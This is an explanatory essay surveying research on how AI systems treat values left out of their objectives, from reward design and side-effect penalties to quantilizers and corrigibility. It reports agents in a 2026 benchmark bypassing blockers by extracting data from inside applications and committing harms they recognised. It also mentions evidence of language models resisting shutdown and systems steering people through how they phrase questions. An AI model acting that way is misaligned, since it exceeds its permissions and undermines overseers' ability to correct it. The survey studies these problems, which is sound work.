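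Here *M̃* is the training environment, and *φ̃* lists how much of each feature the robot would encounter there, on average, if it followed Alice's objective. The product of *w* and *φ̃* is how good that behaviour would be if *w* were right. The number *β* measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is, and *P(w)* is how plausible *w* was to begin with. The term *Z̃(w)* adds up the same exponential for every objective Alice could have written, so rating all behaviour highly doesn't make a set of weights more probable.

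There is no lava in training, so the lava entry in *φ̃* is zero whatever Alice writes. Her choice therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start.

Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The average is 0, so a robot that averaged over the candidate objectives, as Armstrong's does, would drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes around it.

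They tested this on grid maps with 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. Alice's objective came from a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The robot still learned to avoid lava, because objectives that penalised those unfamiliar numbers were as likely as the one she wrote. It did much worse when Alice's objective relied on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The robot had to infer what she wanted from routes planned on the classified map, and that map has a more complicated relation to the raw numbers.

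Suppose the council tried its instruction on several plans that all left the city equally quiet. A system using this method would be unsure how much quiet matters and would avoid disturbing it. But if the plans differed in how quiet they left the city and the council didn't notice, the system would treat the instruction as evidence that quiet matters little. The method is therefore better at protecting things that didn't vary in the trials than things that varied but were overlooked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's mistakes is simple and doesn't cover systematic ones.

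The method also depends on the true objective, or something close to it, being among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) no longer requires the true objective to be a weighted sum of features, but its system still needs a prior over possible objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid unfamiliar lava but also an unfamiliar pot of gold.

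### The world as people left it

People often forget to mention preferences that the world already satisfies. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) treats the present state of the world as evidence about these preferences. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it to avoid a vase. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact.

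Suppose, for illustration, that Alice would have a one-in-three chance of knocking the vase over on each trip across the room if she didn't care about it. The vase would then survive ten trips only 1.7% of the time. If she does care, it would nearly always survive. A robot that finds the vase intact after ten trips should therefore raise its odds that she cares by a factor of about 58.

Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to everything in the room. For each possible set of weights *θ* that Alice might have, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the state it finds, *s*₀:

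$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

The method assumes that Alice usually acts in ways that serve *θ*. The robot finds the *θ* that makes the present state most likely and combines it with the stated objective. The table compares this method with three others: following the instruction literally, penalising any difference from the starting state, and *relative reachability*, which penalises making states harder to reach than they would be if the robot had done nothing.

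| Situation | Literal instruction | Penalise any change | Relative reachability | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Fragile toy train that keeps moving | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instruction | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, which the instruction omits | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
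| Vase that Alice had no reason to go near | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the second situation, the robot that penalised any change broke the train to keep it where it was. The battery example shows the main advantage of inferring what people want. Both penalties discourage using up a battery because that is irreversible, but Alice wants the train to run. The robot that inferred her preferences worked this out from the running train and the missing battery.

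The last row is more worrying for unlisted values. The robot knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival gave the robot no evidence about whether she did. When the robot allowed for every possible starting position, it did avoid the vase, because some routes would have taken her past it.

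Shah and colleagues also mention the oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but their actions are not the reason it is there, so the method would not infer that they want it. The same goes for anything people have never been able to destroy. The method is weakest where a powerful system could do the most damage, because such a system could do many things that nobody has done before, and the present state of the world contains little evidence about whether people would object to them.

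Evidence about things people could have changed can also mislead. In the battery example, the robot could hardly distinguish Alice wanting the train to run from Alice disliking having batteries, so it concluded both. A system that studied a city might conclude that residents like traffic noise, which has accompanied their jobs for a century, or that they love their old town, when in fact nobody could afford to rebuild it.

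The original method needed hand-picked features and complete knowledge of how the room worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models, and a simulated robot reproduced a specific skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it. This setting is more realistic, but copying a skill doesn't test whether the robot would avoid harming something its instructions left out.

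### Keeping options open

Another approach doesn't try to discover what people want. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so a system that keeps many goals achievable may also protect the unknown goals that people have. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, had earlier proposed a method based on this idea, *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. As Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write it, the system maximises

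$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

*R(s,a)* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. *Qᵢ(s,a)* is how well the system could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is the average change in the system's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and *λ* sets its weight.

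The penalty counts increases in ability as much as decreases. If a robot expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch would increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the robot from doing so. The aim is partly to keep people able to correct a mistaken objective.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested the idea in five small grid worlds. Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The robot still avoided bumping into a person or pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. It also left its off-switch alone, provided it could predict the delayed effects of its actions. They normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve others, random goals that discouraged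 side effects should have been extremely rare.

The benchmark in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) has billions of states, while these grids had only dozens. *SafeLife 1.0* described side effects as a large unsolved problem. The benchmark is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In the tasks that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used, an agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, which stand in for an unlisted value. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with what they would have been without the agent. The table compares an AUP agent that had a single auxiliary goal with an agent trained on the reward alone.

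| Task | Side effects, compared with the ordinary agent | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The agent disturbed fewer green patterns in every task, although its objective did not refer to them, and it lost reward in only one task. But about a quarter to three quarters of the damage remained. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green patterns better in some tasks. However, the agent with this penalty consistently received less reward, and usually none when yellow cells appeared at random.

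The single auxiliary goal was also based on what the agent had seen, rather than purely random. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, then learned to compress its observations into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. When the goal was instead based on a random weighting of the pixels, side effects fell substantially in only one of the four tasks. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of the result in the small grids, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had no firm explanation for this.

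*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a closely related method, which rewards a system for staying able to do whatever people might ask next. Each future task is to reach some state of the world, and all states are treated as equally likely targets. If the system is *N* steps away from the target, the task is worth *γ* raised to the power *N*, where *γ* is slightly less than 1. This reward alone led a robot in a simulated sushi restaurant to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eaten sushi is no use for future tasks. The method therefore also calculates *N′*, the number of steps to the target from the state the world would have reached if the robot had done nothing, and uses the larger of *N* and *N′*. Saving the sushi then earns nothing, because it would have been eaten anyway. The exact version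 of the method avoided all interference and side effects in the worlds small enough to run it. In a puzzle with three boxes, where only an approximate version was feasible, the robot caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an ordinary robot.

### Random goals as a second kind of broad sample

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) samples goals instead of asking people what they value, and none of these goals needs to match a human value. AUP can protect a human value if harming it would also change the system's ability to achieve some of the sampled goals. This could cover values that nobody can put into words, and even values that nobody holds yet.

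Testing against random goals is more likely to reveal a harm that affects many goals, just as a survey is more likely to pick up a value that many people hold. If a stuck crate affects half of all goals, there is a 97% chance that it affects at least one of five random goals. If gutting the houses of an old town affects one goal in a thousand, there is a 97% chance that it affects none of 30 random goals.

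Adding goals makes the system more likely to detect a change, but it doesn't increase the expected penalty, because the formula averages over the goals. If gutting the houses affects one goal in a thousand, the expected penalty is a thousandth of what it would be if every goal were affected equally. A system with a million goals would therefore detect the change but might still gut the houses.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suspect that goals are closely related in the real world too, since time spent on one thing is time lost for others. This is plausible for large physical changes, such as fires or broken machines, but less so for friendship. A system may have nearly the same opportunities to rearrange buildings, money and electricity in a city where nobody has friends as in a city full of friends.

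The formula also measures only the *system's* options, which may differ from people's. Suppose a city's system sends heavy traffic through a quiet district but could stop it again tomorrow. It has lost almost no options, while the residents may lie awake for thirty years. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a result that makes this precise. If two states are at most *k* steps apart in either direction, the system's ability to achieve any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

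$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 0.996, as in the small grids, ability can be at most 250, and it can differ between two states ten steps apart by at most 9.8, or about 4% of that maximum. The penalty for moving between such states is therefore light. This is useful when a robot moves a crate and puts it back later, but it gives little protection against a harm that the system could easily undo but never does.

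Using goals people might have, such as tasks they often ask for, would make the sample more relevant. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. But feedback can miss the same values that a survey can miss, which is the problem the random goals were meant to avoid.

### Compared with what?

Every penalty on side effects needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare the results with. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and each obvious candidate can fail.

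| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | A robot stops a pallet that was already on its way to a person |
| The world if the system had never acted | A robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be destroyed |
| The world if the system did nothing at this step | A robot opens a door to go out and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

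The first two failures occurred in the experiments in *Conservative Agency*. With the second baseline, the rescued vase counts as an unwanted change for as long as it stays intact, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues object to that approach with the door example. The robot receives the same penalty for opening the door whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world where the robot never acted, but that baseline made the other robot put the vase back.

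Inverse Reward Design needs a reference point too, because a worst-case plan depends on what counts as zero reward. If zero is the value of staying in the starting position, an uncertain robot tends not to move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each route with the average features of the training environment, but thought the right choice would depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), an extension, lists several ways to plan cautiously, including comparison with baseline features.

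"Doing nothing" is especially hard to define for a system that already runs a city. If it stopped acting, the water supply might fail. The council could instead use its staff's current routine as the baseline, but this would protect only what that routine preserves. If the old buildings are collapsing from neglect, their loss is part of the baseline, and the penalty gives the system no reason to repair them. Krakovna and colleagues accept this result because their method is meant to stop a system from causing harm, not to make it prevent harm that would happen anyway.

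### When caution stops everything

Nearly everything a powerful system does affects something that somebody might value. If it avoided every such effect, it would do nothing. Waiting for more information wouldn't solve the problem, because there could always be another unlisted value. In SafeLife, the AUP agent stopped moving when the penalty was high enough. In the small grids, the robot never reached its goal if *λ* was above 1.

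A moderate *λ* works only if harmful plans are heavily penalised relative to their benefits. Suppose a hospital is worth 1 to the system, and building it changes the system's average ability to achieve random goals by 0.3. The system will build it as long as *λ* is below about 3.3. Suppose also that replacing the old town with offices is worth 0.5. If this changes the average by 0.25, any *λ* above 2 prevents it, so a *λ* of 3 would save the old town and still allow the hospital. But if it changes the average by only 0.05, preventing it takes a *λ* above 10, which would also prevent the hospital.

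Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high *λ* and lowering it until the system does something useful. If replacing the old town changes the average by only 0.05, the system would demolish it once *λ* fell below 10, but would not build the hospital until *λ* fell below about 3.3. Somebody must also judge at each step whether the system is still safe, which is hard if the harm is to something nobody has thought of.

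### Side effects of language-model agents

The experiments from 2017 to 2020 used simple worlds and specially built agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long, realistic computer tasks, tests agents based on language models and checks for side effects in some of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made real progress on the tasks but often caused harm along the way, even though language models know a great deal about what people care about and might be expected to avoid obvious side effects without a formula. When something blocked the agents, they tended to bypass it, for instance by extracting data from inside an application instead of using its interface.

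*SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that an agent can detect only by combining two harmless facts. For example, an email might mention a nut allergy and a recipe might contain almonds. The paper's subtitle summarises the finding that agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". If agents commit harms they already recognise, better inference about what people value probably wouldn't be enough to prevent them, which strengthens the case for a mechanism that acts on the choice itself.

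Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP's penalty for this purpose. The original requires calculating how well an agent could achieve each auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose *λ*, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. In their version, several weaker language models each score the possible actions, and the penalty for an action *a* is

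$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|$$

where *qᵢ* is the score from overseer *i* and *a*₀ is a safe default action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of its own score minus *λ* times this penalty. After every step, *λ* changes by *η*(*ℓ* − *α*), where *ℓ* is the harm just observed, *α* is the rate of harm that the designers will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 10% and *η* at 0.1, one violation raises *λ* by 0.09 and each safe step lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in ten involves a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate cannot exceed the target, even in an environment designed to cause trouble, provided the default action is always harmless and the overseers never score any other action exactly like it.

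They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which ethical violations often help the player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the default was whichever action involved the fewest violations. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. Violations count only if the agent could have avoided them.

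| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent committed about two fifths fewer violations without losing reward. Stricter targets reduced reward, and always choosing the default reduced it by about a third. Overman and Bayati note that their method controls a long-run average and isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

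For unlisted values, the more important change is that five overseers replaced the random goals. They scored harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, which somebody had chosen in advance, so a loss of quiet would be penalised only if it changed one of those scores. The adjustment of *λ* also depends on harms that somebody recognises. If nobody counts a lost quiet street as a violation, the method records a safe step and lowers *λ*, making the system slightly less cautious about the next step.

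## Does limiting optimisation or correcting the objective protect the rest?

Penalties on side effects miss any loss they don't measure. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit harm without measuring it. Her *quantilizer* pursues its proxy only through actions that people might have taken anyway. Other researchers propose letting the system optimise while people correct its objective, or replacing the list of values with an instruction to do what people want.

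### Choosing from the top hundredth

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, explains the procedure. The system starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by its proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Suppose the council's staff are equally likely to draft any of 10,000 plans. With *q* = 0.01, the system ranks the plans by health and income and picks one of the best 100.

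This makes bizarre plans unlikely. A maximiser built to reduce cancer might spread another fatal disease so that fewer people lived long enough to get cancer. Hardly anyone would choose that plan, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it either.

More precisely, a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Let *D(a)* be the probability that a person takes action *a*, *Q(a)* the probability that the quantilizer does, and *h(a)* the harm it would do, which is never negative. Then

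$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from ordinary behaviour. Nobody has to know what *h* is, so the bound covers harm to values nobody listed.

With *q* = 0.01, expected harm can be up to 100 times what it would be if people acted as usual. This limit is more reassuring when people rarely do the harmful thing.

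| Ordinary plans that destroy the old town | Highest possible chance under the quantilizer |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% |

The last row is plausible because sacrificing an unlisted value is often a good way to raise a listed one, so plans that do this are likely to rank near the top. If 1 plan in 100 replaces the old town with offices, those plans may also be the best for income, in which case the quantilizer always picks one of them. A quantilizer therefore protects unlisted values much better against harms that people almost never cause than against harms they cause fairly often.

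Repetition weakens the protection further. A 1% chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance over a hundred independent decisions. Suppose destroying the old town takes three successive decisions, each of which staff would make 1% of the time. Staff would destroy the town one time in a million, but a quantilizer that treated each decision separately might do it every time. The quantilizer could instead choose among complete thirty-year plans, but then somebody would have to estimate how likely people were to adopt each one. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the starting distribution.

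A larger *q* is safer and may lower the average proxy score only slightly. If the proxy scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth 2.7 and the top millionth 4.9. Moving from the top hundredth to the top millionth less than doubles the gain but multiplies the limit on harm by 10,000. The restriction also applies to good plans. If staff would think of a brilliant plan only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most once in ten million.

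A system that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser as the easiest way to reach its target. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely do this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the starting distribution. That is less reassuring if people ordinarily build powerful maximisers.

### What the demonstrations have to show

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the system receives, and an implicit part, which the designers left out. The system also sees demonstrations of people doing the task. A related post, *When to use quantilization*, argues that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes.

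Suppose the implicit reward averages at least −*k* in the demonstrations and never exceeds *c*. Then the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{explicit reward}]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

The last term is needed because good and bad effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose half of the staff's plans add a park, which is worth 1 in quiet, and half add a main road, which is worth −1. On average the plans do no harm to quiet, so *k* is 0. But if roads are better for income, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 always builds a road and loses 1, the most the formula allows. With *q* = 0.01, the formula allows a loss of up to 99. If there is no limit on how good the unlisted effects might be, a quantilizer has no useful guarantee, and imitating people is safer in theory.

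Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car is supposed to reach a finish line but is rewarded for being far to the right, so an ordinary optimiser parks on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot is rewarded for leaning forward, and falls over. In the third, a pinball player scores by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumes the designer does not want.

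The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimisers on all three tasks. Compared with a system that only imitated people, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, so these experiments don't show that the guarantee contributed much to the results. Carey notes that the systems had only a sample of human behaviour and could only approximate the right distribution. The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

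### Penalising the average departure

Developers of language models more often limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from the one they started with. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{D(a)}$$

where *D* is now the original model's behaviour and *P* is the new model's. It averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely each action has become, so a huge change in a rare action may barely affect it.

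Suppose the original model would do something disastrous one time in a billion. Raising that chance to 1% while leaving the relative chances of everything else unchanged gives a divergence of only about 0.15. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of about 4.6, roughly thirty times as large, but its chance of doing the disastrous thing is at most one in ten million.

A penalty on divergence therefore fails if the proxy overrates a rare, disastrous action so much that the gain in proxy score outweighs the penalty. In Cross and colleagues' construction, a rating scale with a maximum of 1 limited the spike, but many reward signals have no maximum. Carey found a related weakness in systems that choose one action by adding a score for imitation to a score for reward. Their losses can be unlimited because they may choose an action that people would practically never take.

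### Holding the rest fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem predicts that omitted values fall to their minimum, also propose two remedies. One is to require the system to leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. With those attributes fixed, the proxy scores the listed ones as people would, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value.

In Neth's example, happiness and beauty both start at 2. Happiness would rise to 4 while beauty stayed at 2, for a total of 6, compared with 4.25 if the system maximised happiness freely. But this approach would only keep beauty at its current level, just as it would not restore quiet to a city that had already lost it.

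Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Methods that preserve future options are attempts to do this approximately.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Their other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and give the system a new proxy, keep the old one, or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the system might sacrifice an enormous amount of quiet for a tiny gain in income before anyone could react. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately.

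Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it never wastes resources. It may reduce an unlisted attribute such as quiet, but only to gain a listed one. People should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add the most true value for the resources they use. Near the current state, any gain in a proxy based on this list will also be a gain in true value. When the world has moved too far for this to hold, people choose a new list. The guarantee also requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and not to interfere with their ability to revise its objective.

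Combining the remedies works even better. At each step, people list only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else fixed. Suppose a city's true value is income plus health plus quiet, and the squares of the three can add up to at most 75. The city starts with 1 of income, 5 of health and 7 of quiet, for a total of 13. Income is the most sensitive and quiet the least, because the more the city has of an attribute, the more of the limit another unit uses.

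| Method | Income | Health | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Maximise income alone | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 8.66 |
| List income and quiet, hold health fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The combined method reaches the best feasible state in one step here. With more attributes it might take many steps, but under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions it always converges to the best outcome. Quiet still falls from 7 to 5 in the best overall outcome.

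Neth objects that these remedies need measurements that were missing, which is why a proxy was needed. The council must be able to measure quiet to add it to the list at the right moment, and must know how true value responds to each attribute to calculate sensitivities. If it could do all this, it could have written a better objective. Holding the unlisted attributes constant is also difficult when nobody can measure them. Some machine learning researchers use several proxies at once, which reduces the problem but can still miss whatever none of them measures.

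The objection is strongest against the combined method. Leaving something alone can require less knowledge than improving it. A council can fence off an old street without knowing what people love about it, but it can't protect friendship that way. It also can't protect a value that nobody has thought of, unless that value happens to depend on something the council has already protected.

### Stopping when things get worse

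Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less information. People build the best proxy they can and let the system pursue it. If things start getting worse, they stop the system, try to build a better proxy and repeat. They only need to know whether life is improving overall, so they don't have to measure true value or identify which attribute is declining.

This advice fits the pattern in which optimising a proxy helps at first and then does harm. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues (2023) observed a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model, a more realistic setting than his two-attribute example. If true value always rose smoothly to a peak and then fell slowly, people could stop shortly after the peak and lose little.

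Neth lists several ways this could go wrong. Harm may take years to appear. True value may fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's actions, in which case stopping the system would be a mistake. Laws or institutions may keep the system running after everyone knows the proxy has failed. An AI system may also resist being switched off, and Neth cites some evidence of this in language models, although he says it is unclear how much of it is role-play. Still, he thinks building a system that people can switch off is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.

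Even a fairly quick reaction can come too late to protect a particular value. Suppose Neth's world starts with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, and people notice a problem only when they are worse off than at the start. By then happiness has risen to 4 and beauty has fallen to 2. If the lost beauty was a cathedral, stopping the optimisation won't bring it back.

The rule also never takes effect if the total keeps rising. In another of Neth's examples, true value is *x* + 2*y* and the system maximises *y*, so true value rises at every step while *x* disappears. People who wanted to preserve *x* itself would have to monitor it, which they can do only if they know it matters.

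Sudden failures are a further problem. In the earlier example of a proxy with a thin spike at the worst state, *expected* true value fell gradually as optimisation pressure grew, but people would not see that decline. They would see an almost perfect world each time until the system landed in the spike, and by then it would be too late to stop.

### Pointing at what people want

Each of these corrections relies on people noticing what the objective left out. *Indirect specification* tries to shift that task to the system. Instead of listing health, income and quiet, the council tells the system to do what residents want, or what they would want if they knew more and thought it over. If the system really pursued that, quiet would no longer be an unspecified value, because the instruction would cover it without naming it.

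Researchers disagree about how much a system must know before such an instruction is safe. Armstrong argued in an online debate that even modest requests depend on most of human values. People want an AI to have some effect on the world, but not a large or dangerous one, and human values determine what counts as large or dangerous. For example, moving a tonne of earth matters little in a quarry but is serious in a cemetery. On his view, an AI that could be trusted to make a cup of tea without unacceptable side effects would already know so much about people's preferences that little would be left to specify.

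One critic answered by comparing two requests that a woman called Alice might make to an assistant. She could ask it to help with whatever she is doing, but to do nothing whenever it is unsure that she would approve. Or she could ask it to turn her preferences into a formula and maximise that formula in every possible situation. The first request seems manageable for a careful assistant who watches and asks questions. The second is much harder, and a single misunderstanding could be disastrous.

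The critic also thought that Armstrong was treating values as a list in which every item takes the same effort to add. A system could watch many videos and form a general idea of what people consider uncontroversial. More complicated norms would take more watching, but making the system care about following them would be no harder. Another critic agreed that a safe system needs some information about human values, but called this a weak conclusion because the language model GPT-3 already contained a lot of it. In this critic's view, an AI only needs to act as a well-motivated human assistant would.

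Armstrong replied with a harder case, in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs is deployed, and that either one will put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Doing nothing also affects the result, so it is no longer a neutral choice. The critics would have the AI explain the options and ask people which they prefer. If the answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI should ask people how they want to be asked. If that didn't settle the matter, it could take an average or choose at random.

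The critics seem to be right about tea, but their case is weaker for a system that runs a city, because it relies on the system being able to do nothing safely. The critic with the Alice example accepted this, and thought people should not put such an AI in charge of anything where inaction is dangerous, such as an electricity grid. Inaction is also dangerous for an AI that runs a city's water supply for thirty years. Asking becomes harder with scale too. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and is unsure about 1% of them, the council has to answer 100 questions a day. The system also has to recognise which decisions raise a question, and it might never ask about a new road timetable that slowly makes it harder for neighbours to meet.

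Another objection is that if developers write the test for acceptable actions by hand, a system that searches for plans that pass will tend to find ones that violate something nobody wrote down. This is the proxy problem again, with "acceptable" as the proxy. The objector concluded that the system's ideas can't come from the test. An AI that started from the kinds of plans people make, as a quantilizer does, would be less exposed to this problem.

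The system might also influence the answers by phrasing its questions to steer people toward a particular reply. One critic suggested that the AI should only be able to request a review, while people inspected a record of its reasoning that it couldn't edit. Another participant worried that AI systems would become so persuasive that people could no longer tell a good argument about values from one designed to win them over. If people came to believe that quiet didn't matter, a perfectly obedient system would help them get rid of it.

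### Would nearly right values correct themselves?

Christiano has argued that a system needn't start with exactly the right values if it is *corrigible*, which roughly means that it helps people to correct it. A system with slightly wrong values would normally pass them on to its successors, along with any new errors. But a corrigible system tries to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if its estimate of those preferences is only approximate, the estimate includes the overseer's wish to see it improved. There should therefore be what Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction, a range of many slightly different starting points that lead to the same good result.

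Wei Dai questions this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. The overseer may be wrong about their own values, assuming that people can be wrong about such things. For example, people may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs, and reward others for moral certainty. They may not know which new experiences, or which changes to their own minds, are safe. A corrigible system that faithfully served such an overseer would preserve these errors unless the overseer corrected them.

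So a basin around corrigibility is enough only if the people and the AI together also tend to move towards the right values. But if there is a broad basin around human values, Dai points out, a system that tried to learn those values directly and got them slightly wrong might equally move towards the right ones. Christiano's argument would then be a weaker reason to prefer corrigibility.

One reply was that the basin is probably broad in some directions and narrow in others. A simple invented model shows why this matters for unlisted values. Let *e* be the size of the error about one value. Each round of correction leaves a fraction *r* of the old error and adds a new error *m*:

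$$e_{\text{next}}=r\,e+m$$

If people check how well the system understands health, *r* might be 0.8. With *m* at 0.02, the error about health settles at 0.1 wherever it starts. If nobody checks how well the system understands quiet, *r* is 1 and that error grows by 0.02 every round, even though the same system can correct itself about health.

The reply's author thought the basin could be broad if people were careful enough, for instance by building a system that found and removed mistakes in its own reasoning faster than it made new ones. General principles of good reasoning might be easier to get right than particular values, and could expose errors that nobody was looking for. In the model, this would bring *r* below 1 even for quiet errors. Dai doubted that humanity would be that careful, and estimated that at most about three people were working full time on how such reasoning should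 work.

Another commenter thought that mistaken values would be an existential disaster only if they became permanent, and that corrigibility was meant to prevent that. Dai objected that an overseer who refuses to hear opposing arguments could make mistakes permanent with a corrigible AI's help. Dai also thought a system that tried to learn values directly might be safer in this respect, because people could inspect what it had learned, see that something was wrong with their own attitudes, and address it.

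A third commenter asked whether the process has only one end point. An AI that runs a society affects how people grow up, and those people then correct the AI. Each step might seem reasonable to everybody at the time and still lead, over several generations, to a future that people today would reject. In the council's city, residents who remember quiet nights may complain when the traffic gets louder, but their grandchildren may not complain because they may never have known a quiet night. Later generations might know better than people today, if they were more intelligent and better informed. Or the process might have damaged their judgement, as it would have if they spent their lives with electrodes stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains.

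The commenter proposed a test for each case. One could decide between people today and a more intelligent generation by giving both sides' facts to a human reasoner more capable than either, and accepting the verdict if it was clear and consistent. One could detect damage by asking whether people could still survive as hunter-gatherers, which people with the electrodes clearly could not. The grandchildren in the noisy city would pass that second test, so it wouldn't detect anything they had lost.

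## Do language models trained on some values respect others?

Researchers can leave a known value out of a language model's training and then check how the model treats it, but they can't test whether it respects a value that nobody has thought of. Tests on known values probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, because a value that occurs to a tester is likely to be one that people often write about, and language models learn mainly from what people write.

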